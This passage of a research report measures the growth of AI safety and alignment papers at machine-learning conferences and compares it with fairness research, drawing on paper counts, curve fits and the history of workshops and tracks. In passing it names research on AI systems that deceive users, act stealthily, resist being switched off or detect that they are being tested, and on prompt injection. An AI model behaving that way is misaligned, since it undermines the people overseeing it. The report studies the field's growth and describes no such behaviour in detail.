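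The other check is Silva's study, which counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025, an eightfold rise compared with 7.4-fold in the census over the same period. The similarity is weaker confirmation than it appears because Silva used a newer model from the same company and almost the same four classes. However, Silva also had a model from a different family repeat the sorting on a sample, and the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to either safety or ethics. Agreement is easy when most papers belong to neither, but it remained high after a correction for chance (0.89, where 1 is perfect). This is fairly good evidence that language models can identify papers on either topic, but weaker evidence that they can tell safety from ethics.

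### The comparison with fairness papers

One way to compare the two fields is to start each in the year it had about ten papers, which avoids arguments about founding events. Fairness had 10 papers in the NeurIPS main track in 2017, and safety had 9 across the three conferences in 2019.

| Years after the start | Fairness, NeurIPS main track | Safety, three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (2017) | 9 (2019) |
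| 1 | 16 | 26 |
| 2 | 36 | 31 |
| 3 | 36 | 48 |
| 4 | 50 | 101 |
| 5 | 71 (2022) | 370 (2024) |

For the first three years, through 2022, safety papers grew about as fast as fairness papers had. Safety then pulled ahead, and by its fifth year it had grown 41-fold, compared with sevenfold for fairness at the same point. Safety's fourth year was 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. The starting points are not quite equivalent, because ten papers at one conference make up a larger share than nine across three, but this affects the levels and not the growth rates.

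The choice of starting year matters more when an event defines it. If alignment research began with ChatGPT in 2022, it is three years old in 2025, and how its growth compares with that of fairness research at the same age depends on which of the three starting dates for fairness is used.

Fairness papers in the NeurIPS main track rose from 16 in 2018, the year of the first fairness conference, to 50 in 2021, a factor of 3.1. Safety papers rose by a factor of 15.5 over the equivalent three years, and chance cannot plausibly explain the difference.

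Dating fairness research from 2016, the year of the reporting on COMPAS, gives the best-matched pair, but there is no main-track figure for 2016, so the comparison has to begin one year after each field's starting point. From then to year three, fairness grew from 10 papers to 36 (3.6-fold) and safety from 101 to 744 (7.4-fold). Safety probably grew faster, but the fairness counts are so small that the difference is only just at the edge of what chance could produce.

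**2014, the first fairness workshop.** The main-track series begins when fairness was already three, so there is nothing to compare.

The result for 2016 is weaker than it first appears. NeurIPS had only four fairness papers that year, including workshops, so at most four were in the main track. By 2019 the main track had 36, at least a ninefold increase. If only two of the four were in the main track, the increase was 18-fold, which is faster than safety grew after ChatGPT. Counts that include workshops also favour fairness, rising 28-fold between 2016 and 2019 and 17-fold between 2015 and 2017.

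But those multiples start from two and four papers, and nearly any topic can multiply quickly from a base that small. Safety already had 48 papers in 2022, and it was still doubling within a year when it had several hundred. Fairness slowed much earlier, taking three years to double from 2019 to 2022, once it had a few dozen main-track papers. So above a few dozen papers, safety has grown faster whichever year counts as year zero, but whether it grew faster at the very start depends on that choice.

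The contrast between safety and fairness is sharper when measured as a share of conference papers. Dividing the AI Index's fairness counts by Silva's totals for accepted NeurIPS papers gives 1.9% of the main track in 2020, 2.1% in 2021 and 2.7% in 2022. At that pace the share doubles about every four years, compared with 13 and a half months for safety. Fairness had averaged about 2% from 2017 to 2019, so it mostly grew along with the conference. Conference growth explains only about a third of the doublings in safety papers since 2022.

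Safety's share of papers was 6.1% in 2025, three years after ChatGPT. Fairness's share at NeurIPS was 2.7% six years after the reporting on COMPAS. The fairness count comes from a title search, which finds fewer papers than a model that reads abstracts, but the search would have had to miss more than half of all fairness papers for the two shares to be equal.

The reconstructed forecast predicted that alignment would take five years to go from marginal to established. Safety papers have grown faster than that, so fairness looks like a poor guide to speed. This fits Rohin Shah's view that more dangerous problems draw a stronger response. There could also be a simpler explanation, which is that machine learning as a whole turned to language models after 2022 and much of safety research is about them. The yearly counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

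### Where alignment research was before 2022

More people were working on AI safety in 2021 than the census count of 31 papers might suggest. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a moderated website for alignment researchers, and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. Together, the two sources grew from fewer than 20 items a year in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022, an increase of at least 20-fold in five years.

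Part of that growth comes from the opening of the forum in 2018, which gave researchers somewhere to post short notes they might otherwise have kept to themselves. The count of preprints dropped sharply after 2019, but Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their collection had missed recent work. They trained a classifier on the papers they already had and used it to find more among other AI preprints. With these additions, the number of preprints rose about as fast as the number of forum posts.

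Alignment therefore had a substantial literature before it had much of a presence at the main conferences. Some of the rise in accepted papers since 2022 must come from researchers who now submit to NeurIPS what they would once have posted online. If so, the 15.5-fold growth overstates how much the research has expanded, though not how far it has moved into academic machine learning. Kirchner and colleagues' figures can't be used to estimate how many of the accepted papers would once have been posted online instead.

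### Counts that include fairness: the Emerging Technology Observatory

Broader counts of safety research show much slower growth. The largest comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO defines AI safety research as work on ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This covers alignment, explainability, robustness to noisy data, unwanted bias and methods for making systems satisfy a given definition of fairness. It excludes most research on privacy and arguments about what fairness ought to mean.

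To apply the definition, analysts labelled a set of articles by hand. The team then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to predict those labels, and kept the rules whose safety labels were correct at least 74% of the time. They used these rules to label a larger set of articles automatically, trained a classifier on that set and ran it over every English-language AI article in their database. ETO describes the definition as deliberately broad and the totals as estimates.

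ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315% over the period. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312%. At either rate, output roughly quadrupled in five years, doubling about every 29 months. Safety made up about 2% of all AI research in both periods.

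Timing explains some of the gap between these figures and the census. The Observatory's world totals stop in 2023, when the census had only 101 safety papers, and most of the growth at the main conferences came afterwards. The rest is mainly dilution. If a proportion w of a category grows by a factor g while the remainder grows by a factor h, the whole category grows by

w × g + (1 − w) × h.

When w is small, even a very large g barely changes the total. The Observatory's category averaged about 7,500 articles a year from 2018 to 2023. If 1% of the category had grown 15-fold while the other 99% quadrupled, the total would have grown 4.1-fold instead of fourfold. The prominent research clusters that ETO identified included algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from), all of which had sizeable literatures before ChatGPT.

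Newer figures from ETO run to 2024 and give totals by country. American researchers contributed to 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. But their yearly output rose by only 66%, a doubling time of almost seven years, while output grew by 365% in China and by 1,481% in India. Over the same period, safety papers in the census rose from 9 to 370. American universities and companies are prominent at the main conferences, so it is hard to see how the 66% growth and the census growth could describe the same research. ETO seems to be measuring the spread of work on reliable AI in general across the world's journals, of which alignment is a small part.

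Because this category includes fairness research, the Observatory's total is hard to use for testing whether alignment research is growing the way fairness research did. A rise in the total could come from either field, and if fairness research levelled off while alignment research grew quickly, the total would partly hide both changes.

### Counts that include fairness: the AI Index

The AI Index uses keywords to count papers on "responsible AI", an umbrella term for fairness, privacy, transparency, security and safety, at six conferences: the main three plus FAccT, AIES and AAAI (another large general conference). It counted 992 papers for 2023 and 1,278 for 2024, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 1,521 for 2025. The table combines these totals with subtopic counts from that report and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). A paper can belong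 to more than one subtopic.

| Year | All responsible AI | Fairness and bias | Security and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 329 | 57 | 162 |
| 2020 | 489 | 98 | 168 |
| 2021 | 644 | 150 | 215 |
| 2022 | 696 | 169 | 285 |
| 2023 | 992 | 212 | 276 |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 408 | 521 |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 462 | 641 |

The total number of safety papers grew 2.2-fold from 2022 to 2025, doubling about every 32 months. In 2025 it rose by 19%, while the number of papers accepted at the three main conferences rose by 38%. According to Stanford HAI, responsible AI's share of papers at the general conferences has stayed near 8% since 2019.

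The subtopic counts contradict the census more directly because they use the same method for both fields. Security and safety papers grew 2.2-fold from 2022 to 2025, while fairness papers grew 2.7-fold, so on these figures safety has not outpaced fairness since ChatGPT appeared.

Dilution accounts for part of this. The AI Index included 162 security and safety papers in 2019, while the census included 9 safety papers from the three main conferences that year. Most of the 162 were probably about older problems, such as small changes to a photograph that make an image classifier misidentify it. The census classifies some work of that kind as reliability research.

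But dilution cannot be the whole explanation. In 2025 the AI Index counted 641 security and safety papers at six conferences, fewer than the 744 safety papers that the census found at three of them. The keyword search must be missing many papers that a language model classes as safety from their abstracts. The Index may count some of them under transparency, since the census includes interpretability in safety. Others may use terms that aren't on the keyword list, a bigger problem when a field's vocabulary changes quickly.

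The keyword counts also fluctuate in ways that are hard to attribute to changes in research. According to Stanford HAI, between 2023 and 2024 responsible AI's share of papers fell from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS but rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML. The same community submits to both conferences within months of each other, so a change in researchers' interests is unlikely to explain the opposite trends. The census is the more believable source for growth in safety papers since 2022. The AI Index's fairness series is more reliable than its safety series because the vocabulary of fairness had largely settled by 2019.

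## Whether the curve has the same shape

If alignment research grows the way fairness research did, its share of papers should rise slowly at first, then climb steeply and level off. The share of safety papers has risen slowly and then steeply, but it is hard to tell whether it has begun to level off.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

The logistic formula for such a curve is

share(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀))).

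K is the ceiling, r the steepness and t₀ the midpoint, when the share is half of K. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the share is close to K × exp(r(t − t₀)), which doubles every ln 2 / r years.

The early approximation equals [K × exp(−rt₀)] × exp(rt). Early data can determine r and the value of the bracket, but not K and t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling K and moving the midpoint t₀ later by one doubling time leaves the bracket unchanged, so the early curve stays almost the same.

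Suppose unchecked exponential growth would have brought a topic to 1% of papers by now. With a ceiling of 10%, the share would be 0.91%, and with a ceiling of 20%, it would be 0.95%. At a conference that accepts 5,000 papers, those shares are about 45 and 48 papers, but chance alone moves such a count by about seven.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem gets worse if the true curve is S-shaped but not exactly logistic. If a topic grew at a constant rate until it reached half its ceiling and only then slowed down, even perfect data from the first half would contain no information about the ceiling.

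Sandberg and colleagues also found a typical mistake in their simulations. When they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as the cases came in, the estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived. Early estimates of the ceiling similarly drift towards twice the current level, and they suggest treating these estimates as a lower bound. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, describes the same bias towards low ceilings and recommends favouring the fit with the highest ceiling.

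### Two series from ten conferences

In a November 2026 study, Silva and Serena Oduro, of the Data & Society Research Institute, tracked safety and ethics together. They classified 69,290 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from the three main machine-learning conferences, AAAI, three language-processing conferences, and three conferences on ethics and society.

Silva and Oduro define safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. Ethics covers harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for. A paper on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem. Silva and Oduro chose this narrow definition of safety because AI companies' safety frameworks use it, but argue that it leaves out harm to Black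 people.

In the first stage of classification, a language model read every title and abstract and kept 8,374 papers, with instructions to keep any it was unsure about. The second stage used a longer prompt to sort these papers by whether safety or ethics was a side note, a goal equal to others, or the main goal. Removing the papers where it was a side note left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

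Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, but their share stayed between roughly 5% and 7%. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, when ethics papers made up 6.0% of the total.

When one field overtook the other depends heavily on the definition of safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition that includes robustness and explainability. They found 2,874 purely safety papers and 2,959 purely ethics papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, so the two fields were about the same size over the period. When Silva and Oduro looked up the same papers in their own data, they found that they had put 81% of the ethics papers under ethics, but only 27% of the safety papers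 under safety. They had put another 31% of the safety papers under reliability and 32% under general machine learning, and they explain that the papers under general machine learning use safety vocabulary in another sense.

In every year, the share of papers that passed the first stage of the screen was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the share that also passed the second. Silva and Oduro take this steady gap as a sign that the growth does not come from how they set the screen. That is a good argument about the rise in percentage points, but not about the growth multiple, because adding 1.5 points to both the starting and final shares turns safety's 13-fold rise (from 0.5% to 6.4%) into a fourfold one (from 2.0% to 7.9%).

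The lower series is more believable. When one author hand-checked a sample of disagreements between two models, every screening error was a paper that the first stage should have dropped. Still, percentage points are a safer measure of the curve's shape because they depend much less on how one treats half-committed papers.

### Whether fairness research has reached a plateau

A flat share for ethics does not show that fairness research has levelled off, because fairness's share could have fallen while privacy's grew. Fairness seems to have held steady within ethics, though. Silva and Oduro found that it stayed near 40% of ethics papers throughout, and privacy near 22%. Fairness was therefore about 1.8% of all papers in 2020 and 2.4% in 2025.

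The AI Index's keyword counts offer a separate check. Dividing its fairness papers at six conferences by Silva and Oduro's totals for the same six gives these shares:

| Year | Fairness papers | All accepted papers | Fairness's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 98 | 5,417 | 1.8% |
| 2021 | 150 | 6,253 | 2.4% |
| 2022 | 169 | 6,646 | 2.5% |
| 2023 | 212 | 8,580 | 2.5% |
| 2024 | 408 | 11,738 | 3.5% |
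| 2025 | 462 | 15,945 | 2.9% |

Fairness's share barely moved from 2021 to 2023, jumped in 2024 and then lost about half of that gain. The AI Index's keyword counts fluctuate for reasons unrelated to research, so the 2024 peak may not be real. Over the four years from 2021, the share rose by half a percentage point while the number of papers tripled. The share was close to a plateau, though "slow upward drift" describes it slightly better.

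If the plateau in fairness research began in 2021, it came five years after the reporting on COMPAS and about seven after the first fairness workshop. With the same five-year interval after the release of ChatGPT, safety's share would level off around 2027. It would level off much higher, since safety's share is already more than twice the share at which fairness slowed.

### Three readings of the safety curve

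The conference census has the longest series for safety at the three main conferences. Its shares since 2022 are below, with the change from the previous year in percentage points and as a percentage of the previous year's share.

| Year | Safety's share | Gain in points | Proportional rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.96% | 0.3 | 45% |
| 2023 | 1.53% | 0.6 | 59% |
| 2024 | 4.15% | 2.6 | 172% |
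| 2025 | 6.07% | 1.9 | 46% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.34% | 2.3 | 37% |

The share began rising faster between 2023 and 2024 and has since gained about two percentage points a year. The ten-conference study shows the same change, with gains of 2.5 points in 2024 and 2.4 in 2025.

The share's growth has clearly slowed in proportional terms. If it had kept growing at its average percentage rate for 2022 to 2024, the share would have reached 18% in 2026. It gained about a third of a percentage point more in 2026 than in 2025, but chance alone could easily move that difference by a full point in either direction, so it is not evidence of acceleration.

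Safety's share has grown roughly linearly since 2024. A straight line rising 2.1 percentage points a year passes within about a tenth of a point of all three shares in that period, which is closer than we would expect given chance error. This line is the simplest description of the recent data, but three data points are very few. It also can't describe the whole history, because it would put safety's share at zero in early 2022.

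**Approaching a ceiling.** A logistic curve with a ceiling of about 18% and a midpoint in early 2026 can pass exactly through the same three shares. Sandberg and colleagues warn about fits that put the ceiling at roughly twice the current level and the midpoint at roughly the present date, as this one does, so we can learn very little about the future from it.

The estimated ceiling is also very sensitive to the 2026 share, which could plausibly end up anywhere between 7.6% and 8.9% once this year's NeurIPS papers are added. A share of 7.6% would lower the fitted ceiling to 9.4%, barely above the current level, while at 8.9% no logistic curve with a finite ceiling passes through the three points. The 18% curve also fits the earlier years badly because the jump in 2024 was too abrupt for a smooth S-curve. It implies about 180 safety papers in 2023, but the census found 101.

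The straight line and the 18% curve would be hard to tell apart for years. They predict shares of 10.4% and 10.7% for 2027, and they stay within one percentage point of each other until 2030. A low ceiling would be apparent much sooner, since a curve with a ceiling of 9.4% predicts a share of only 8.5% for 2027.

Other topics show that a steep rise can stop quickly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracked keywords in 80,814 papers from the three main conferences plus a language conference (ACL) and a computer-vision conference (CVPR), and found that many topics stay marginal for years and then surge within one to three years. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from 128 in 2022 to 1,696 in 2024 and 2,101 in 2025. But their share of all papers at the five conferences went from 1.5%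 to 11.8% and then slipped to 10.6% over the same years.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, had the opposite history. Khanbayov and Kurban describe it as growing steadily, and the number of papers on it rose almost ninefold between 2017 and 2025. But its share hardly changed, going from 5.6% to 6.1%. When the number of papers keeps rising, a topic's share can stay flat for many years without people in the field noticing.

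Safety had not peaked by the second year after its 2024 jump, so it has already gone longer without peaking than diffusion models did. It has not yet plateaued, as fairness later did, but fairness had not clearly plateaued at the same stage either.

### Relabelled work and the rise of language models

Some of the new safety papers may be old kinds of work under a new label. Silva and Oduro count robustness work as reliability research when the system is a narrow image model and as safety research when it is a language model or an agent. So a researcher who switched from fooling image classifiers to fooling chatbots would move into the safety class without changing aims.

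A worst-case assumption limits how large this effect could be. Silva and Oduro classed 549 safety papers across all six years as adversarial robustness or red-teaming (attacking a model to find out how it can misbehave). Even if all 549 were relabelled and all appeared in 2025, removing them would leave 733 safety papers that year, or 3.6% of the total, about seven times safety's share in 2020.

Silva and Oduro found that safety became more central to safety papers as their number grew. This is some evidence against the idea that researchers are adding safety language to papers on other subjects because it is fashionable, since one would then expect more papers in which safety is only a side note. The evidence is limited because they gave their model only abstracts, and researchers can write an abstract to make a paper look like safety research.

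The spread of language models is a more serious complication. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with a language-model keyword up to 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. These papers' share of all papers at the five conferences they studied rose at least 4.8-fold, from under 4% in 2022 to 19% in 2025. Safety's share at the main conferences rose 6.3-fold over the same three years. Most of that rise would therefore have happened even if safety had remained a fixed proportion of language-model research. The comparison is rough, because the conferences differ and a keyword search probably misses some early papers on language models.

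A student who studies whether a chatbot deceives its users is doing safety research, whatever led the student to chatbots. But if language models' share of conference papers stops growing, safety's share can keep rising only if a larger fraction of language-model papers is about safety. This has happened to some extent since 2023, as safety's share grew fourfold while the share of language-model papers grew 2.4-fold.

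The rise of language models has also changed where people publish. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) followed 4,181 established researchers in natural language processing, the field that gets computers to work with human language. They published about 4% of their papers at general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2015, and 31% in 2025. Some of the safety papers at these conferences might therefore have gone to a language conference a few years earlier.

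Migration contributes little to the overall trend, though it may matter for individual conferences. If it explained much of the rise, safety's share would have grown more slowly in a count that covers both kinds of conference than in the census, which covers only the main machine-learning conferences. But the share rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 6.4% in 2025 in Silva and Oduro's count, which covers both kinds, and from 1.5% to 6.1% in the census.

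### Larger conferences

According to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, ICML received 12,107 submissions in 2025 and accepted 3,260. In 2026 it received 24,661 and accepted 6,552. Submissions and acceptances both roughly doubled, so the acceptance rate stayed at about 27%.

Using shares instead of counts removes the effect of this expansion only if the additional papers cover the same mix of topics as the rest, and they do not. The three main conferences grew by 3,344 papers between 2024 and 2025, and safety papers made up 374 of the increase, or 11%. They made up 12% of the increase the year before. At ICLR and ICML in 2026, they again made up between 11% and 12% of the increase, assuming that safety's share of papers at those two conferences in 2025 was the same as at all three together.

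These figures are the best reason to expect a slowdown. If safety continues to supply 11% or 12% of the growth, its overall share will approach that level and then level off. Safety's share rose sharply in 2026, when ICLR and ICML together grew by 72%. If they grew by 40% in 2027, its share would reach about 9.2%, compared with 10.4% on a straight-line projection. But safety's contribution to growth may not stay at its present level. It was only 3% between 2022 and 2023, so it has already more than tripled.

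### AI-assisted writing

Language models also make papers easier to produce. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applied detection software to computer-science preprints. Among preprints other than review articles, the software flagged 2.7% as AI-written in 2023 and 23.3% in 2025.

Researchers disagree about how much drafting with language models raises output. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), by Kusumegi and colleagues, estimates that researchers who adopt the models produce between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. The study dated adoption from the first month in which a detector flagged one of a researcher's abstracts. A reply, *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026), criticizes this method because researchers must post a paper that month to be flagged, so their output can seem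 to rise at adoption even if the software makes no difference. The critics found the same apparent rise in simulated data with no true effect and in real data from before ChatGPT.

An increase in output from AI-written papers, however large, would raise safety's share only if it were larger among safety researchers than in the rest of machine learning. The timing also doesn't fit the steepest part of the curve, because safety's share jumped in 2024, when AI-written papers were only beginning to spread.

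The 2026 figures are more likely to be inflated. ICLR's organisers say that much of the recent rise in machine learning submissions comes from papers with no author qualified to review. These made up about 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026. Submissions to a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, a branch of safety research, rose from 143 in 2024 to 801 in 2026, and the organisers complained of incoherent AI-written papers.

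Peer review seems to stop most of the worst AI-written submissions. The workshop accepted heavily AI-written submissions at a much lower rate than others. NeurIPS (2026) reports that a detector identified only about 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. The same detector gave its maximum score to 28% of submissions to this year's NeurIPS position paper track, up from 8% in 2025, but that track is for arguments and is separate from the main one.

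However, a detector only checks the prose, so it would miss a scientist who has an AI agent run the experiments and then writes up the results by hand. Red-teaming and other work that needs little more than access to a chatbot is probably among the easiest research to automate this way. If so, some of safety's gain in 2026 may reflect experiments becoming easier to run rather than more people taking up the subject.

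## Workshops, conference tracks and dedicated conferences

Safety papers have multiplied faster than fairness papers did, but safety researchers have been slower to build their own institutions. Fairness researchers had a separate conference with published proceedings a little over three years after their first workshop. Safety researchers took longer by most ways of counting, and their dedicated conferences are still small or also cover other fields.

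### How a topic gains a place at conferences

A new topic often starts with a few people meeting informally at a conference on a broader subject. Machine-learning conferences set aside evening slots for these meetings, called socials. Socials don't require paper submissions, so organizers need little more than a room and drinks.

The next step is usually a workshop. Organisers propose a theme, and if the conference approves it, they invite speakers and select short papers themselves. Most workshops are non-archival, meaning their papers don't count as final publications and researchers can still submit them to a conference. Workshops are therefore useful for trying out ideas, but a doctoral student would struggle to build a career on workshop papers.

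A topic gets a recognised place in the main programme when it becomes a subject area, a label that authors pick on the submission form and chairs use to find suitable reviewers. A special track is more independent because it can have its own chairs and reviewing criteria. The most independent arrangement is a separate archival conference, where researchers in the field decide what counts as good work and publish it in finished form.

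Fields can skip steps, and the earlier kinds of meeting often continue alongside the later ones. Safety researchers still held socials in 2025, when they already had workshops, a conference track and dedicated conferences.

### Fairness: from workshop to conference

The first fairness workshop, FAT/ML, took place at NeurIPS in Montreal on 12 December 2014. Its organisers, Hardt and Barocas, wrote in *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* of growing anxiety about the use of machine learning in employment, healthcare, education and policing. They also mentioned the 90-day review of big data that President Obama had called for at the start of the year. The workshop came before the COMPAS controversy, so it partly supports Andrew Critch's view that fairness research answered a political demand.

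The blogger mathbabe, who took part in the workshop, was excited that it had happened at all (*Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*, 2014). When mathbabe left a company in 2011 to study these questions, nobody else seemed to be thinking about them.

FAT/ML called its July 2018 meeting in Stockholm the fifth, which fits a yearly series starting in 2014. The conference's press release implies a slightly earlier start, but this count makes that less likely.

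By then the field also had its own conference, FAT*, which met at New York University on 23 and 24 February 2018. According to ACM FAccT, the conference built on several workshops, including FAT/ML and one on ethics in language processing. It was archival from the start, with the proceedings series PMLR publishing its papers as *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018). The keynote speakers were Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor.

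The second meeting, in January 2019, had eight subject tracks, each with its own chairs. ACM FAccT's *ACM FAT* 2019 Committees* shows that the tracks ranged from theory and privacy to law, policy and critical analysis. Hardt and Barocas, who had organised the first workshop four years earlier, were still helping to run the field's main conference. Hardt was a chair of the track on statistics and machine learning, and Barocas sat on the executive committee.

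FAccT's sister conference, AIES, began at about the same time. AIES's *Call for Papers* lists the 2025 meeting as the eighth, so the first was in 2018 if the conference met every year.

### Safety: workshops and socials

Safety has no single founding workshop. The best-documented early series is SafeAI, which meets at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference. SafeAI held its fifth edition in February 2023, so it probably began in 2019. The 2023 edition received 48 submissions and accepted 17 as full papers and 11 as posters, or 58% in all. FAT* accepted only a quarter of its submissions in its first two years.

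NeurIPS also hosted a workshop on aligned AI in December 2017 and one on machine-learning safety in December 2022. Later workshops have been much larger. The 2026 mechanistic interpretability workshop received 801 submissions, almost 17 times as many as SafeAI received in 2023, though some were incoherent papers written by AI.

The socials drew many people who may not have had papers to present. *ML Safety Social*, by Tamirisa and Bharathi, describes plans for a 90-minute meeting at ICLR in April 2025, with a half-hour panel followed by questions and conversation. They expected at least 150 people. Similar events at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024 had drawn 150 to 300. About 450 people were expected at the first fairness conference, but they had to travel specially for it, whereas most people at a social were already in town.

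Some dedicated safety meetings are closer to workshops than to archival conferences. Two groups in Japan, AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research, held a conference in April 2024 and planned another for April 2025. The *Tokyo AI Safety 2025 Call for Papers* says that editors, not peer reviewers, would choose the papers and might invite authors to present a poster or lead a workshop.

### AAAI's alignment track

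AAAI has gone further than the three main machine-learning conferences in giving alignment a separate place. In *AAAI-23 Special Track on Safe and Robust AI*, Jasour (2022) announced AAAI's first safety track on 13 July 2022, more than four months before the release of ChatGPT. The track covered both the safety of AI systems and a different subject, the use of AI to make other systems safe. AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* warned that the limitations of existing systems could lead to catastrophic failures.

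AAAI had a track on "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI" at its 2024 conference and announced one on "AI Alignment" for 2025. The change of name matters when counting papers, because a paper on verifying a small neural network fits the first title better than the second, even though the 2025 track accepted several such papers.

AAAI (2025) published 66 papers from the first alignment track, and AAAI (2026) published 106 from the second, an increase of 61%. Over the same year, the number of papers under review for the main track nearly doubled to roughly 23,000, according to AAAI (2026). These growth rates are hard to compare because one is for accepted papers and the other is for papers under review. AAAI's preface gives no submission total for the alignment track, so the track's acceptance rate is unknown.

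Some papers in the track are directly about alignment. The 2025 volume has one on whether an AI system will let people switch it off when each side knows things the other does not, and another on using debate to help a weak supervisor train a stronger model. But it also has papers on detecting unfairness in algorithms' outputs, social bias in code written by language models, and test questions that teachers wrote with AI help. The 2026 volume includes a benchmark for Chinese essay writing and a system for diagnosing melanoma. Counting every paper in the track as alignment research would overstate the field's size, and a few of the papers are fairness research.

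AAAI (2026) is continuing the track at its February 2027 conference, and the chairs were due to notify authors on 30 November. The list has grown from 12 to 22 keywords, and the new ones include AI control and monitoring, prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads), and manipulation and sycophancy. "Recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, has replaced "superintelligence". The call also includes the question of what happens to measurement when systems recognise that they are being tested.

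### SaTML and IASEAI

Two conferences could be considered safety's equivalent of FAT*. SaTML (Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning) first met in February 2023. Roytburg and Miller list it with FAccT and AIES as a conference specific to ethics and safety. However, its subject is partly older than alignment, because researchers were studying attacks on image classifiers and leaks of private training data well before chatbots.

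The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in February 2025 and its second in 2026. Its proceedings archive has 58 items, and those from the second conference appeared in July 2026. They include tests of whether advanced models can act stealthily, a proposed international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, a paper on fairness in recommendation systems, and a comparison of AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact. IASEAI deliberately covers both alignment and fairness, so its growth can't be attributed to either field alone.

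Roytburg and Miller presented their study at the second conference and praised IASEAI for bringing the safety and ethics communities together. But they noted that its call for papers still put the two subjects in separate tracks. They proposed joint tracks, with review panels drawn from both communities.

Roytburg and Miller base their case on co-authorship records. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links were between people in the same category. That figure probably exaggerates the separation, because they categorised authors by their papers. Writing a safety paper together moves both co-authors towards the safety category, so some pairs match partly because they wrote together.

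Another of their measures suggests a milder divide. Starting from a safety author and moving from co-author to co-author, one can reach 16.9% of ethics authors within five steps. If the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random across the network, the figure would be 21.5%.

### The dates compared

The table measures each field from an early workshop series, taking early 2019 as the start for safety.

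| Field | Step | Date | Years since workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | FAT/ML workshop at NeurIPS | December 2014 | 0 |
| Fairness | FAT* conference and proceedings | February 2018 | 3.2 |
| Fairness | Eight subject tracks at FAT* | January 2019 | 4.1 |
| Safety | SafeAI workshop at AAAI | early 2019 | 0 |
| Safety | AAAI track on safe and robust AI | February 2023 | 4 |
| Safety | SaTML conference | February 2023 | 4 |
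| Safety | AAAI track on alignment | February 2025 | 6 |
| Safety | First IASEAI conference | February 2025 | 6 |
| Safety | Proceedings of the second IASEAI conference | July 2026 | 7.5 |

Safety took about a year longer than fairness to get a conference if SaTML counts as a safety conference, and about three years longer if only IASEAI counts. In the latter case, it took more than four years longer to reach the July 2026 proceedings. Measuring from the 2017 NeurIPS workshop would add more than a year to each of safety's intervals.

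The gap mostly disappears if we measure from the event that made each field famous. FAT* first met less than two years after ProPublica's article on COMPAS. AAAI's alignment track and the first IASEAI conference came a little over two years after ChatGPT. SaTML and the first AAAI safety track came too soon after ChatGPT to be a response to it, since their organisers must have planned them before its release.

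These dates are weaker evidence than the paper counts, because when a conference starts depends on whether a few people volunteer to organise it, as well as on the size of the field. The one-year difference between FAT* and SaTML could easily be due to chance, but it's harder to explain by chance why no safety conference has become as central as FAccT.

### Where safety and ethics papers appear

In Silva and Oduro's study of ten conferences, general machine-learning and language conferences published 97.1% of the safety papers from 2020 to 2025. The three ethics conferences published only 63 safety papers, but they published 34% of the ethics papers.

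However, the safety figure is almost exactly what an even spread of safety papers would produce, since the general conferences are much larger and published 97.5% of all the papers in the study. The ethics conferences published 63 safety papers, which made up 3.7% of their 1,708 papers, compared with 3.1% at the general conferences. In 2025 the shares were 5.9% at the ethics conferences and 6.4% at the general ones. On these figures, safety researchers neither avoid nor favour the ethics conferences.

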